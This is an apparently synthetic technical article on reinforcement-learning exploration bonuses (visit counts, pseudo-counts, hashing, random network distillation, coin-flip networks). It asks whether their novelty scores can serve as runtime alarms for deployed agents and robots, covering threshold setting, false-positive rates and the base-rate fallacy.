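# Using exploration novelty bonuses to detect unsafe novelty in deployed agents

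## Exploration bonuses and what a deployment alarm requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An exploration bonus is extra reward the program earns during training for reaching situations it has rarely met. Calculating the bonus requires a novelty score, a number that is high for unfamiliar situations and low for familiar ones. Some researchers have proposed using the score after training to warn when the program has entered a situation it cannot handle safely.

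### How the bonus works

The agent is the learning program, which might play a video game or steer a robot. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard loop. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the world moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses using its policy, which maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Often the agent cannot read the state directly and receives only an observation of it, such as a camera image. Two observations can look very different and still call for the same action.

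An agent gathers its own training data. If it only repeats actions that have earned reward, it may never find better ones, but if it keeps trying unfamiliar actions, it gives up reward it could have had. Occasional random actions work well enough when rewards are dense but fail when rewards are sparse, because a random sequence of actions almost never reaches a reward. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles in which even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that learning algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in such games.

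An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The training code replaces the task reward e with a sum:

r = e + i

where i is the bonus. Many versions multiply i by a weight β, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) does, so that the designer can decide how much novelty is worth against the task.

With a small, finite set of states, the bonus can be calculated directly from n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. A common choice is i = 1/√n(s), which gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The average of n noisy measurements typically differs from the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus of that size tracks how wrong the agent's estimate might still be. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces this argument to Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability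 that an average lands far from its expected value. The same paper describes MBIE-EB, Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm, which gives a bonus of β/√N(s,a) for each pair of state and action. *Curious Explorer* (2021) cites a result that a bonus that shrinks faster, such as 1/(1+n), loses the guarantee that the agent will come close to optimal behaviour within a reasonable number of steps.

Counting doesn't work well with images because the agent almost never sees the same one twice, so researchers estimate familiarity instead. Pseudo-counts base the estimate on the probability a density model assigns to a state. Random network distillation (RND) uses a trained network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. With an RND bonus, the best agent of Burda and colleagues often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, while the best earlier methods without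 demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. More recently, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) used an RND bonus in training the language model Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 48.9% accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.6% for a standard training method with no novelty bonus.

### Turning the bonus into an alarm

A deployed policy returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in training, and the action alone does not show whether the policy was trained on anything similar. A deployment alarm would compute the novelty score at every step and, whenever the score passed a threshold, stop the policy, switch to a safer controller or call for help. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that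 parks itself at the side of the road.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) include a penalty for calling for help in the reward. A novice policy, competent on its training tasks, meets unfamiliar tasks and may hand control to an expert at any step. Each step under expert control reduces the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step, so at α = 1 a novice that hands over everything earns roughly nothing. Novelty detection is one of the triggers they consider for the handover. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over across 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell substantially short of the best achievable policy.

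An exploration bonus is appealing as a deployment alarm because the training code already computes it, RND adds little computation, and nobody has to collect examples of failure. After testing RND on images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues suggested that it could detect novelty. *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023) tried RND as a measure of how far to trust a trained controller, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) made it one of two parts of a failure predictor called FIPER.

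Exploration bonuses and deployment alarms have different requirements, though. A bonus has to rank states during learning, so that the agent earns a larger bonus for entering a room it has entered twice than for one it has entered a thousand times. The bonus's absolute size matters much less. Burda and colleagues note that the scale of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and between stages of training, and they correct for this with a running estimate of its spread. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should also fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, since a persistent bonus can pull the policy away from the best one for the task.

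An exploration bonus that ranks options badly usually wastes training time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example. At startup, an agent can either inspect a machine, which reveals whether a bell will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits and colours by a rule already known. Under a count-based bonus of the 1/√n type, every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 steps or more chooses the display. The agent collects varied observations but forgoes the one answer that inspection offers. In a simulator, the designers can change the bonus and start again.

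An alarm has stricter requirements than an exploration bonus. Someone has to set its threshold before deployment, which requires scores on a stable scale. *Reliability Quantification* found that the range of RND values depended on the networks' initial random parameters, so a threshold that suits one trained copy may be wrong for another. Operators also need to know the false-alarm rate, and a missed detection can lead to an accident. How to weigh the two errors depends on the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Auto GCAS, which takes over an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground, with elevator doors. Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on it very rarely intervening needlessly. For elevator doors, failing to detect a person in the doorway is the more serious error, because anyone delayed by a false alarm can take the stairs.

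The warning must also arrive while something can still be done. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored simulated robots to saved points in failed runs and tried again from each one. Of 66 failures by one policy, only 14 had a saved point from which letting the policy continue met the paper's criterion of an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have given the robot an even chance, whichever saved point the alarm came at.

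Testers can mistake an alarm that only detects long trials for one that warns of failure. Robot trials usually stop when the robot succeeds, while failing runs continue to the time limit, so a clock that sounds after a fixed number of steps will separate failures from successes. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a clock on the PushT task. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on failures and on successes, was 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. The clock lost this advantage under a measure that penalizes late alarms.

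### Measuring a detector

Situations that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and those that differ from it are out-of-distribution (OOD). Nasvytis and colleagues divide the anomalies an agent may meet into two types. Sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on a camera lens, change what the agent observes but not how the world behaves. Semantic anomalies, such as altered gravity, change how the world responds to actions. Neither definition involves harm. An agent may cope well with a state it has never seen, which is benign novelty. It may also crash in a state it has seen many times.

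Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as with a coin toss, and remains however much data is collected. An alarm for unfamiliar situations should respond only to epistemic uncertainty. Burda and colleagues list both kinds of uncertainty among the causes of prediction error, along with models too limited for the problem and training that fails to find the best fit, so a large error alone does not identify its cause.

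Two rates describe how the alarm performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of dangerous steps that set it off, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe steps that do. (Studies of OOD detection use "anomalous" and "normal" instead of "dangerous" and "safe".) Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous step scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

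AUROC measures how well a detector ranks anomalous steps above normal ones. Ranking is enough for an exploration bonus, but an alarm also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't set. Nasvytis and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving the threshold open. They set theirs to hit a target false-positive rate and also report detection time, the number of steps before the alarm sounds. A detector with a good AUROC can still make a poor alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks with injected faults such as sensor noise and a stuck actuator. PEDM, a strong existing detector that compares a learned model's predictions with what happens next, reached an AUROC of 0.917, but to catch 95% of the anomalous steps it also had to flag 22% of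 the normal ones. A kernel density estimate, which scores a state by how improbable it is in normal operation, reached 0.715 and had to flag 61% of the normal steps to catch the same share of anomalies.

It also matters whether a false-positive rate counts steps or episodes. Mittag and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that about 5% of steps in fault-free runs would raise an alarm. Their runs last up to 500 or 1,000 steps, so the alarm would sound on about 25 to 50 steps of a full-length fault-free run. Nasvytis and colleagues target a rate of 1% of whole episodes, which is far stricter. Detector scores can also drift during a run. In fault-free runs, the scores of eight of the fifteen detectors changed enough between the earlier and later parts to be mistaken for successful detection, which is why Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty run with a matching fault-free run at the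 same time step.

### When danger is rare

Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps are dangerous, and that an alarm catches 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. In 10,000 steps there are 100 dangerous ones, and the alarm sounds on 90. It also sounds on 5% of the 9,900 safe steps, which makes 495 false alarms. Of 585 alarms in all, 90 are real, or about 15%. In general, if a share p of steps is dangerous and TPR and FPR are the two rates,

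share of alarms that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms in this example to be real. If anomalies occurred on 1% of steps, only about 4% of alarms would be real at PEDM's detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 22%.

Ignoring this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson brought to computer-security researchers' attention in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) calculates how many analysts a network would need to check its false alarms. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check twelve alerts an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

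Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive a similar limit for robots. They calculate the false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting the robot takes as much time as never intervening. That rate is proportional to the odds that a run fails, p/(1 − p), where p is now the share of runs that fail. It rises with the time saved by stopping a run that would fail and falls with the extra time lost by interrupting one that would succeed. In their tests, even a detector that identified every failure immediately could raise false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before it lost time overall. Other things equal, a better policy fails less often, so its alarm has a lower break-even false-alarm rate.

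Researchers disagree about whether novelty scores can meet these demands. Some argue that the scores, especially RND's, are a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty. Others reply that novelty is the wrong thing to measure, because many new situations are harmless and some dangerous ones are familiar. A third group would modify the bonus and use it as one part of a larger monitor. The disagreement is over whether a score that shrinks with repeated visits can still identify new states after training, whether it responds to features that matter to the task, and whether high scores precede failures.

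## How pseudo-counts and state-density estimates score a state

Raw visit counts don't work for images or continuous measurements, such as a robot's joint angles. Nearly every new state has a count of zero, so a frame from a familiar room gets the same score as one from a room the agent has never entered. A deployment alarm based on raw counts would go off at almost every step.

A useful count has to generalise, so that seeing one frame of a room raises the count of similar frames. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives such a count from a learned density model, which estimates any state's probability from the states seen so far.

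### From a probability to a count

Let ρ be the probability that the density model assigns to a state, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same state after training on it once more. For a model that simply records frequencies, ρ is N/n, where N is the number of visits to that state and n is the number of visits to all states. One more visit turns this into (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues impose the same two equations on any density model and treat N and n as unknowns:

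ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting that into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. It is low when seeing a state once more sharply raises that state's probability, and high when the probability barely changes.

Suppose an agent has made 100 visits, two of them to the state being scored, and the model uses visit frequencies as probabilities. Then ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 3/101, or about 0.0297. The formula gives 0.02 × 0.9703/0.0097, which is about 2, the true count. A model of images would also raise the probability of frames similar to those it has seen, so a frame the agent has never seen could have a pseudo-count well above zero.

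Whole images have minute probabilities, so it is easier to work with logarithms. The prediction gain is the rise in log-probability after one more sight, PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ, and it gives an approximate pseudo-count:

N ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1)

In the example, PG is about 0.395, and the approximation gives about 2.06. This is 3% too high because the approximation drops the factor 1 − ρ′, but the error is negligible when ρ′ is close to zero, as it is for images. Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a Bayesian mixture of density models, prediction gain is never smaller than information gain, which measures how much one observation changes the posterior over the models in the mixture. This connects the pseudo-count to epistemic uncertainty about which states occur, not about how to act in them.

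The formula requires a learning-positive model, one in which training on a state never lowers that state's probability. The pseudo-count would be negative if ρ′ fell below ρ, and infinite if the two were equal, so the state would look perfectly familiar in the second case.

Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They estimated how often the chicken had reached the top of the screen, an event that looks different each time because the cars have moved. The pseudo-count was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong.

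A pseudo-count's scale depends on how fast the density model learns as well as on how accurate it is. Bellemare and colleagues compare two simple models that both converge on the true state frequencies. If the model's step size shrinks as 1/n, the pseudo-count approaches the real count. If it shrinks more slowly, as n^(−2/3), each new observation changes the model too much, and the ratio of the pseudo-count to the real count falls toward zero. A rule such as "sound the alarm below five visits" can therefore correspond to different numbers of real visits under different density models. Exploration works well despite this variation. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

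### PixelCNN counts

The original density model, CTS (context tree switching), predicts each pixel from an L-shaped patch of its neighbours. It works on frames reduced to 42 by 42 pixels and eight shades of grey. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from all those before it in reading order. Their agent reached a higher maximum score than its CTS counterpart in 52 of 57 Atari games.

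A neural network fits the theory less well than CTS does. The theory requires the model to train on each state exactly once, in order, and to be learning-positive, meaning that training on a state never lowers its probability. Prediction gain must also shrink as 1/n. Ostrovski and colleagues trained their network on each state once, but it learned best at a constant rate, which keeps prediction gain from shrinking as it should. They corrected this by multiplying the gain by 0.1/√n. The network also sometimes overshoots and lowers the probability of the state it trained on, and in those cases they set the gain to zero.

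These repairs cause problems for an alarm. In the example above, a gain of 0.395 meant about two visits. With the correction, it means about 2,500 visits after 10,000 training steps and about 25,000 after a million. An alarm would have to freeze n along with the network, or the same gain would indicate less novelty as n grew. Setting negative gains to zero is riskier still, because it makes the pseudo-count infinite. An alarm would then miss the state entirely, while an exploring agent would only lose a bonus there.

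*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) compares PixelCNN bonuses with true visit counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent observed as images. After 100,000 steps, the bonuses were on the wrong scale, and states visited once received the same bonus as states visited 25 times, so no threshold on the bonus could separate them.

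### Hashes, clusters and neighbours

Other methods group similar states and count visits to each group. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) converts each state into a short code and counts how often each code occurs. One of its methods, SimHash, multiplies the state by a random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the k results. Each sign records which side of a random plane the state lies on, so states that point in similar directions tend to share a code. A larger k separates states more finely, with 65,536 possible codes at k = 16 and about 4.3 billion at k = 32. A dangerous state may share a code with a familiar one if k is too small, but raising k too far makes almost every code new again.

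Performance also depends on the input to the hash. On Montezuma's Revenge, SimHash on raw pixels scored 0, the same as the agent with no bonus, while SimHash on hand-designed image features scored 238. Tang and colleagues list 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent, which used a different learning algorithm. On Frostbite, another Atari game, SimHash on raw pixels raised the score from 2,869 to 4,683.

Some methods in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions out, also use counts. They use them for anti-exploration, penalising states and actions that are rare in the data so that the policy avoids them. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews two such methods. The accuracy of one depends on its hash function. The other divides the state space into a uniform grid, which can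 put neighbouring data points in different cells. The grid also needs a very large number of cells, for example a trillion if each of 12 dimensions is divided into ten intervals.

*Just Cluster It* (Wagner and Harmeling, 2024) addresses a problem with three-dimensional scenes, where a small turn of the camera changes most of the pixels but little of importance. After each episode, the method clusters the observations using features from a random or pre-trained network. It then compares each cluster's centre with a table of centres from earlier episodes. If the new centre is similar enough to an old one, the method increases the old entry's count. Otherwise, it adds a new entry. The similarity threshold controls how coarsely states are grouped, as the number of signs does in SimHash.

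Nearest-neighbour methods store the states themselves and measure how far a new state is from the closest ones. A kernel density estimate instead places a small bump of probability on each stored state and adds up the bumps' heights at the new state. For an alarm, it matters which states are stored. Wagner and Harmeling describe Never Give Up, an exploration method whose nearest-neighbour score compares a state only with others from the same episode. On its own, that score would mark a state as new at the start of every episode, even if the agent had met it often in training.

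*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) updates its counts when it stores a state. After rescaling the features so that a single radius suits them all, it finds every stored state within that fixed radius of the new one. It sets the new state's count, N, to the number found plus one, and adds one to each neighbour's count. The novelty score is 1/N, so a state with no neighbours scores 1 and a state with nine neighbours scores 0.1. SUN multiplies this score by an estimate of how easily the agent can reach the state, and the agent explores towards the state with the highest product.

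SUN can read the count of a stored state quickly, however many states there are, which helps exploration because SUN repeatedly compares many candidate goals drawn from its memory. A deployment alarm has to score states that are not in the memory, and each one needs the full neighbour search. With a million stored states of 12 features each, the search takes 12 million subtractions at every step. A kernel density estimate needs about as many to score a single state, so SUN loses most of its speed advantage when used as an alarm.

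### Coin-flip networks

Lobel and colleagues train a network to output the count directly. At each visit to a state, the training code flips d fair coins and labels the state with the results, each recorded as +1 or −1. The network learns to predict the labels by minimising squared error. Because each visit produces a new random label, the best prediction for a state is the average of its labels.

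The size of that average tends to shrink as the count grows. After one visit, the average for each coin is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits, the average is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 the other half, so its expected square is 1/2. After N visits, the expected square is 1/N. The mean of the d squared outputs therefore estimates 1/N, and its square root estimates the 1/√N bonus. With the 20 coins that Lobel and colleagues used, chance alone typically puts the estimate of 1/N off by about a fifth of its true value at two visits and nearly a third at high counts. In the image grid where PixelCNN failed, the coin-flip network's bonuses followed the true counts closely.

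The network tends to output values near zero for states very different from its training data, and these values imply an enormous count. This is especially a problem for an alarm, because the least familiar states would look the most familiar. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, frozen random network, scaled so that its average square is 1. If the trained network outputs zero for a new state, the total implies a count of about one. The correction depends on the trained network's output staying close to zero on unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can check for every input that might arise after deployment.

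Training also needs a large memory of past states. If the memory is too small, frequently visited states drop out and later reappear as novel, which would cause false warnings in an alarm. For Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million states and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for their other experiments. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses the same kind of network to count states in a language model's reasoning, and describes it as a less resource-intensive alternative to density models.

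### What each score needs after training

An alarm has to score every new state quickly, using only the data and networks the deployed system has. The methods differ widely in the time, data and networks they need.

| Score | What the system keeps | Work for each new state |
|---|---|---|
| State density from a neural network | The density model | One evaluation |
| Pseudo-count from a density model | The density model and a saved copy of its settings | Two evaluations, a trial update and a rollback |
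| Hash count | The hash function and a table of counts | One code and one lookup |
| Neighbour count or kernel density estimate | The training states | A comparison with every stored state, unless an index narrows the search |
| Coin-flip network | The trained network and the frozen random one | One evaluation of each |

The pseudo-count needs a trial update because ρ′ is the probability the model assigns to a state after training on it. During exploration, this takes little extra computation because the model has to learn from the state anyway. After deployment, the system must undo the update, or a flagged state will score as less novel next time. A full rollback restores the network's weights and the running averages that many training algorithms keep. CTS doesn't need this rollback because it can calculate the prediction gain without changing its parameters.

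Speed is also an obstacle. Ostrovski and colleagues saved time with one of their agents by calculating the PixelCNN bonus on only a random quarter of steps. An alarm that sampled steps this way would miss an isolated dangerous step three times in four.

Raw density takes much less computation than a pseudo-count. The first equation of the derivation gives N = nρ, so the two scores would rank all states identically if n were the same for every state. In a learned model, n varies from state to state because it depends on how strongly the model responds to one more observation of that state. The two scores can therefore disagree about which of two states is less familiar.

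### State density in deployed controllers

Few studies have directly tested pseudo-counts as deployment alarms. Researchers have used state density more, both to restrict a controller's actions and to warn of failure.

An agent restricted to actions whose density in the training data is above a threshold can still reach a state where no action is permitted. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that starts at position 0 on a line and gets a higher reward for moving right. The training data contain many moves to the right from positions 0 to 9, but none to the left from positions 1 to 9. At position 10, the data are spread over so many different actions that each one falls below the threshold. A planner that checks ten steps ahead finds only permitted moves to the right, so the agent sets off. From position 1 onwards it has no permitted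 way back, and at position 10 it has no permitted action at all. A longer planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the state with no permitted actions can lie further along the line.

A Lyapunov density model takes the future into account. Let E(s,a) be the negative logarithm of the density of action a in state s, so that unfamiliar pairs have high values. The model G satisfies

G(s,a) = max{E(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′)}

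where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. G is thus the worst unfamiliarity that the agent will meet even if it does its best to avoid unfamiliar states from then on. If G is exact and the planner keeps it below a threshold, the agent always has a way to stay within familiar territory. In the example, it would move left to position −10, where the data show that it can stay put. A learned G has errors, and the guarantee weakens as they grow.

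Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and insulin dosing for a simulated patient. They compared it with a density threshold, with disagreement among five learned models of the dynamics, and with no restriction. At each method's best threshold, the Lyapunov density model earned the highest reward on all three tasks. The hopper fell over when the threshold was too loose, stood still when it was too strict, and hopped to its goal when it was in between. If none of the planner's candidate actions met the restriction, a backup policy took over, much as it would after an alarm.

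The experiments don't show how much novelty alone helps. For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues assigned low density by hand to states where an episode had ended early, so the restriction relied partly on known failures. All the planners looked only one step ahead, which puts a plain density threshold at a disadvantage. The tests measured reward and failure rate but not how often the restriction blocked a harmless action.

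*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a related filter, which adjusts a controller's actions to keep the system close to its training data. The filter was tested in 20 simulated navigation runs and 20 simulated driving runs, which measured collisions and how much the filter intervened. The paper acknowledges that the filter cannot guarantee that the system stays in-distribution.

*DRARL* (2025), a method for improving self-driving policies, uses density to identify unfamiliar traffic situations. A motion-prediction network generates a batch of likely next states from the current and past ones, and a kernel density estimate turns the batch into a probability distribution. If the state that actually follows has a probability below a threshold, DRARL classifies it as out-of-distribution. The score therefore measures how unexpected a state is given the states before it, so a common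 state can still score as anomalous if it is unlikely to follow them.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design closest to a deployment alarm. The system, FAIL-Detect, monitors robots that learned tasks such as folding towels by imitating human demonstrations. It trains a normalizing flow, a network that transforms observations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Observations from successful runs land near the centre, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. Xu and colleagues expected this score to work better than the observation's density, which is hard to calculate accurately when observations have many dimensions.

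FAIL-Detect then uses scores from held-out successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of the task. This procedure, called conformal prediction, limits the false-alarm rate on successful runs if new runs resemble the held-out ones. Xu and colleagues compared the flow score with eight others, including RND, and reported that it gave the best results overall. FAIL-Detect also caught failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors. Their trials included some benign novelty. When a towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, the robot usually failed to fold it but sometimes succeeded.

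In fault-injection tests by Mittag and colleagues, a kernel density estimate had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.958 for the best detector, which checks whether each transition fits the action the agent took. They also tried adding a simple density score to that detector, based on how far each state-action pair lay from the average pair in normal operation. The score was meant to catch agents in unfamiliar states where transitions were still predictable, but it brought no discernible improvement. Most of the injected faults, such as corrupted sensors and actuators, disturbed transitions, so the density score had few chances to help.

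## How random network distillation scores a state

In random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues score a state using two neural networks that receive the same observation. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has collected. The novelty score is the predictor's error, which is usually small on observations like those it was trained on and larger on others. RND uses no density model, table of counts or memory of past states.

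### From observation to score

The target network turns an observation x into a list of k numbers, f(x). The numbers have no meaning, and all that matters is that the same observation always produces the same list. The predictor outputs its own list, f̂(x), and the score is the squared distance between the two:

score(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose k is 2 and the target's output for some frame is (0.8, −0.3). An untrained predictor might output (0.5, 0.1), for a score of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After training on similar frames it might output (0.78, −0.28), for a score of 0.0008.

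The training code collects a batch of experience and scores each observation in it before training the predictor on that batch. It scores the state that an action leads to, so an alarm built the same way would sound only once the agent had reached an unfamiliar state. Each score takes one pass through each network.

How fast the scores fall depends on how fast the predictor learns, which the designer controls. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 parallel copies of a game to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the observations so that the bonus would fade at the same rate as before. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which applies RND to a text-based dungeon game, multiplies the predictor's training loss by 0.01 because the bonus often collapsed quickly. As with pseudo-counts, the same score can correspond to different numbers of visits in different set-ups.

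### Whitening the input and scaling the output

Before an observation reaches either network, the code whitens it by subtracting each pixel's running mean and dividing by that pixel's running standard deviation, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. Before training begins, an agent acts at random to collect observations for initializing these statistics. The policy network instead receives pixel values divided by 255.

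Whitening matters more for a frozen random network than for a trained one, because a trained network can adjust its weights to suit badly scaled inputs. Suppose a pixel only takes values between 0.50 and 0.52. This input to the frozen target is almost constant, so the target's output barely changes from frame to frame. The predictor then has only one output to learn, which will be nearly right for new frames too. If the pixel's mean is 0.51 and its standard deviation is 0.005, whitening stretches its values to between −2 and 2, and the target's output varies enough to tell frames apart.

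Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, trained agents on Super Mario Bros. with the bonus as the only reward. The RND agent scored zero when they replaced whitening with division by 255. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, tried a variant of RND in which the target network also learns. On Montezuma's Revenge, their agents reached the same maximum reward with whitening, with only the mean subtracted and with no preprocessing, although preprocessing affected how fast the agents learned. They ran each version only twice.

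Clipping keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the input, but it discards information that an alarm might use. For a pixel with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, values of 160 and 250 are 6 and 15 standard deviations above the mean, but clipping reduces both to 5.

The networks receive a single greyscale frame, whereas the policy receives four consecutive ones. One frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the score doesn't rise when something in a familiar scene moves at an unfamiliar speed.

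The last step divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return (the discounted sum of future bonuses), not of the individual bonuses. Yuan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bonus and found that agents using almost any of them failed to explore without some such scaling. For an alarm, dividing every score by the same number changes which states exceed a given threshold, but not the ranking of states or the AUROC.

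### Four sources of error

Of the four causes of high prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, only the first is novelty:

1. The predictor has had few similar examples to learn from.
2. The quantity it has to predict is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or its model class is too limited to fit the quantity. This is called misspecification.
4. Training has failed to find the best predictor in the model class.

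An older kind of bonus rewards errors in predicting the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Training never eliminates these errors for random events, so an agent rewarded for them may watch coin tosses indefinitely. This is called the "noisy-TV problem", after the standard thought experiment of a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent with the older bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while the RND agent averaged 8,152.

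RND removes randomness as a cause of prediction error because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also removes misspecification, because the predictor receives the same input as the target and the designer can choose an architecture for it that is capable of matching the target. Random static can still score high because each frame is a new image.

The remaining sources of prediction error are lack of data and imperfect training. An exploration bonus can tolerate some imperfect training, since more training usually corrects it. But an alarm uses the predictor as it is at deployment, and if that predictor fits some familiar states poorly, those states will keep causing false alarms.

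### The digit experiment

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros stood for states the agent has visited often, and the other digit for states it has rarely visited. They then measured the predictors' average error on held-out images of the second digit. The error fell as the training set included more examples of that digit.

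The test images were new, so the predictor had generalised from the training examples and not just memorised them. The decline was also gradual, which suits an exploration bonus. The experiment is weaker evidence that prediction error would work as an alarm. Each proportion required a separately trained predictor, so the curve compares the same digit under different predictors, whereas an alarm has to compare different inputs under one predictor. The curve also shows average errors. Two groups of images can have different averages and still overlap too much for any threshold to separate them, and the results include neither a true-positive rate nor a false-positive rate. The experiment also doesn't test for danger, since an unfamiliar digit is neither safe nor unsafe.

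Burda and colleagues also used the experiment to answer an objection they raise to their own method. A sufficiently powerful optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target on every input. Such a predictor exists, since a copy of the target would be one, and it would give every state a score of zero. They found that standard gradient-based training did not generalise this far on MNIST, but this evidence comes from small images and one training procedure. An alarm could also fail with a predictor that is far from a perfect copy, if it happened to match the target on dangerous states the agent had never visited.

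Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give theoretical support to the reply. They analyse infinitely wide networks and training that runs until it converges. Their equations imply that

final error at x = initial error at x − weighted sum of the initial errors at the training points

where the weights depend on how strongly training on each point changes the network's output at x. At a training point the two terms cancel and the error is zero. Suppose there is a single training point and every initial error is 1. A point very like it, with a weight of 0.9, keeps an error of 0.1 and so a score of 0.01. A point unlike it, with a weight of 0.1, keeps an error of 0.9 and a score of 0.81. In this setting, then, even unlimited training leaves a signal away from the data. Real networks have finite width,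 and their internal features change as they learn, which the analysis excludes.

### Montezuma's Revenge

RND became known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 3,700 for the best earlier method. OpenAI announced in *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* that RND was the first method to exceed average human performance on the game. Even agents that received no game reward consistently found more than half the rooms. A single run of the version in CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning code, later scored 7,100 points. Other methods have since scored much higher. Chovanec's *challenging Montezuma's Revenge* lists a score of 43,000 for Go-Explore in 2021.

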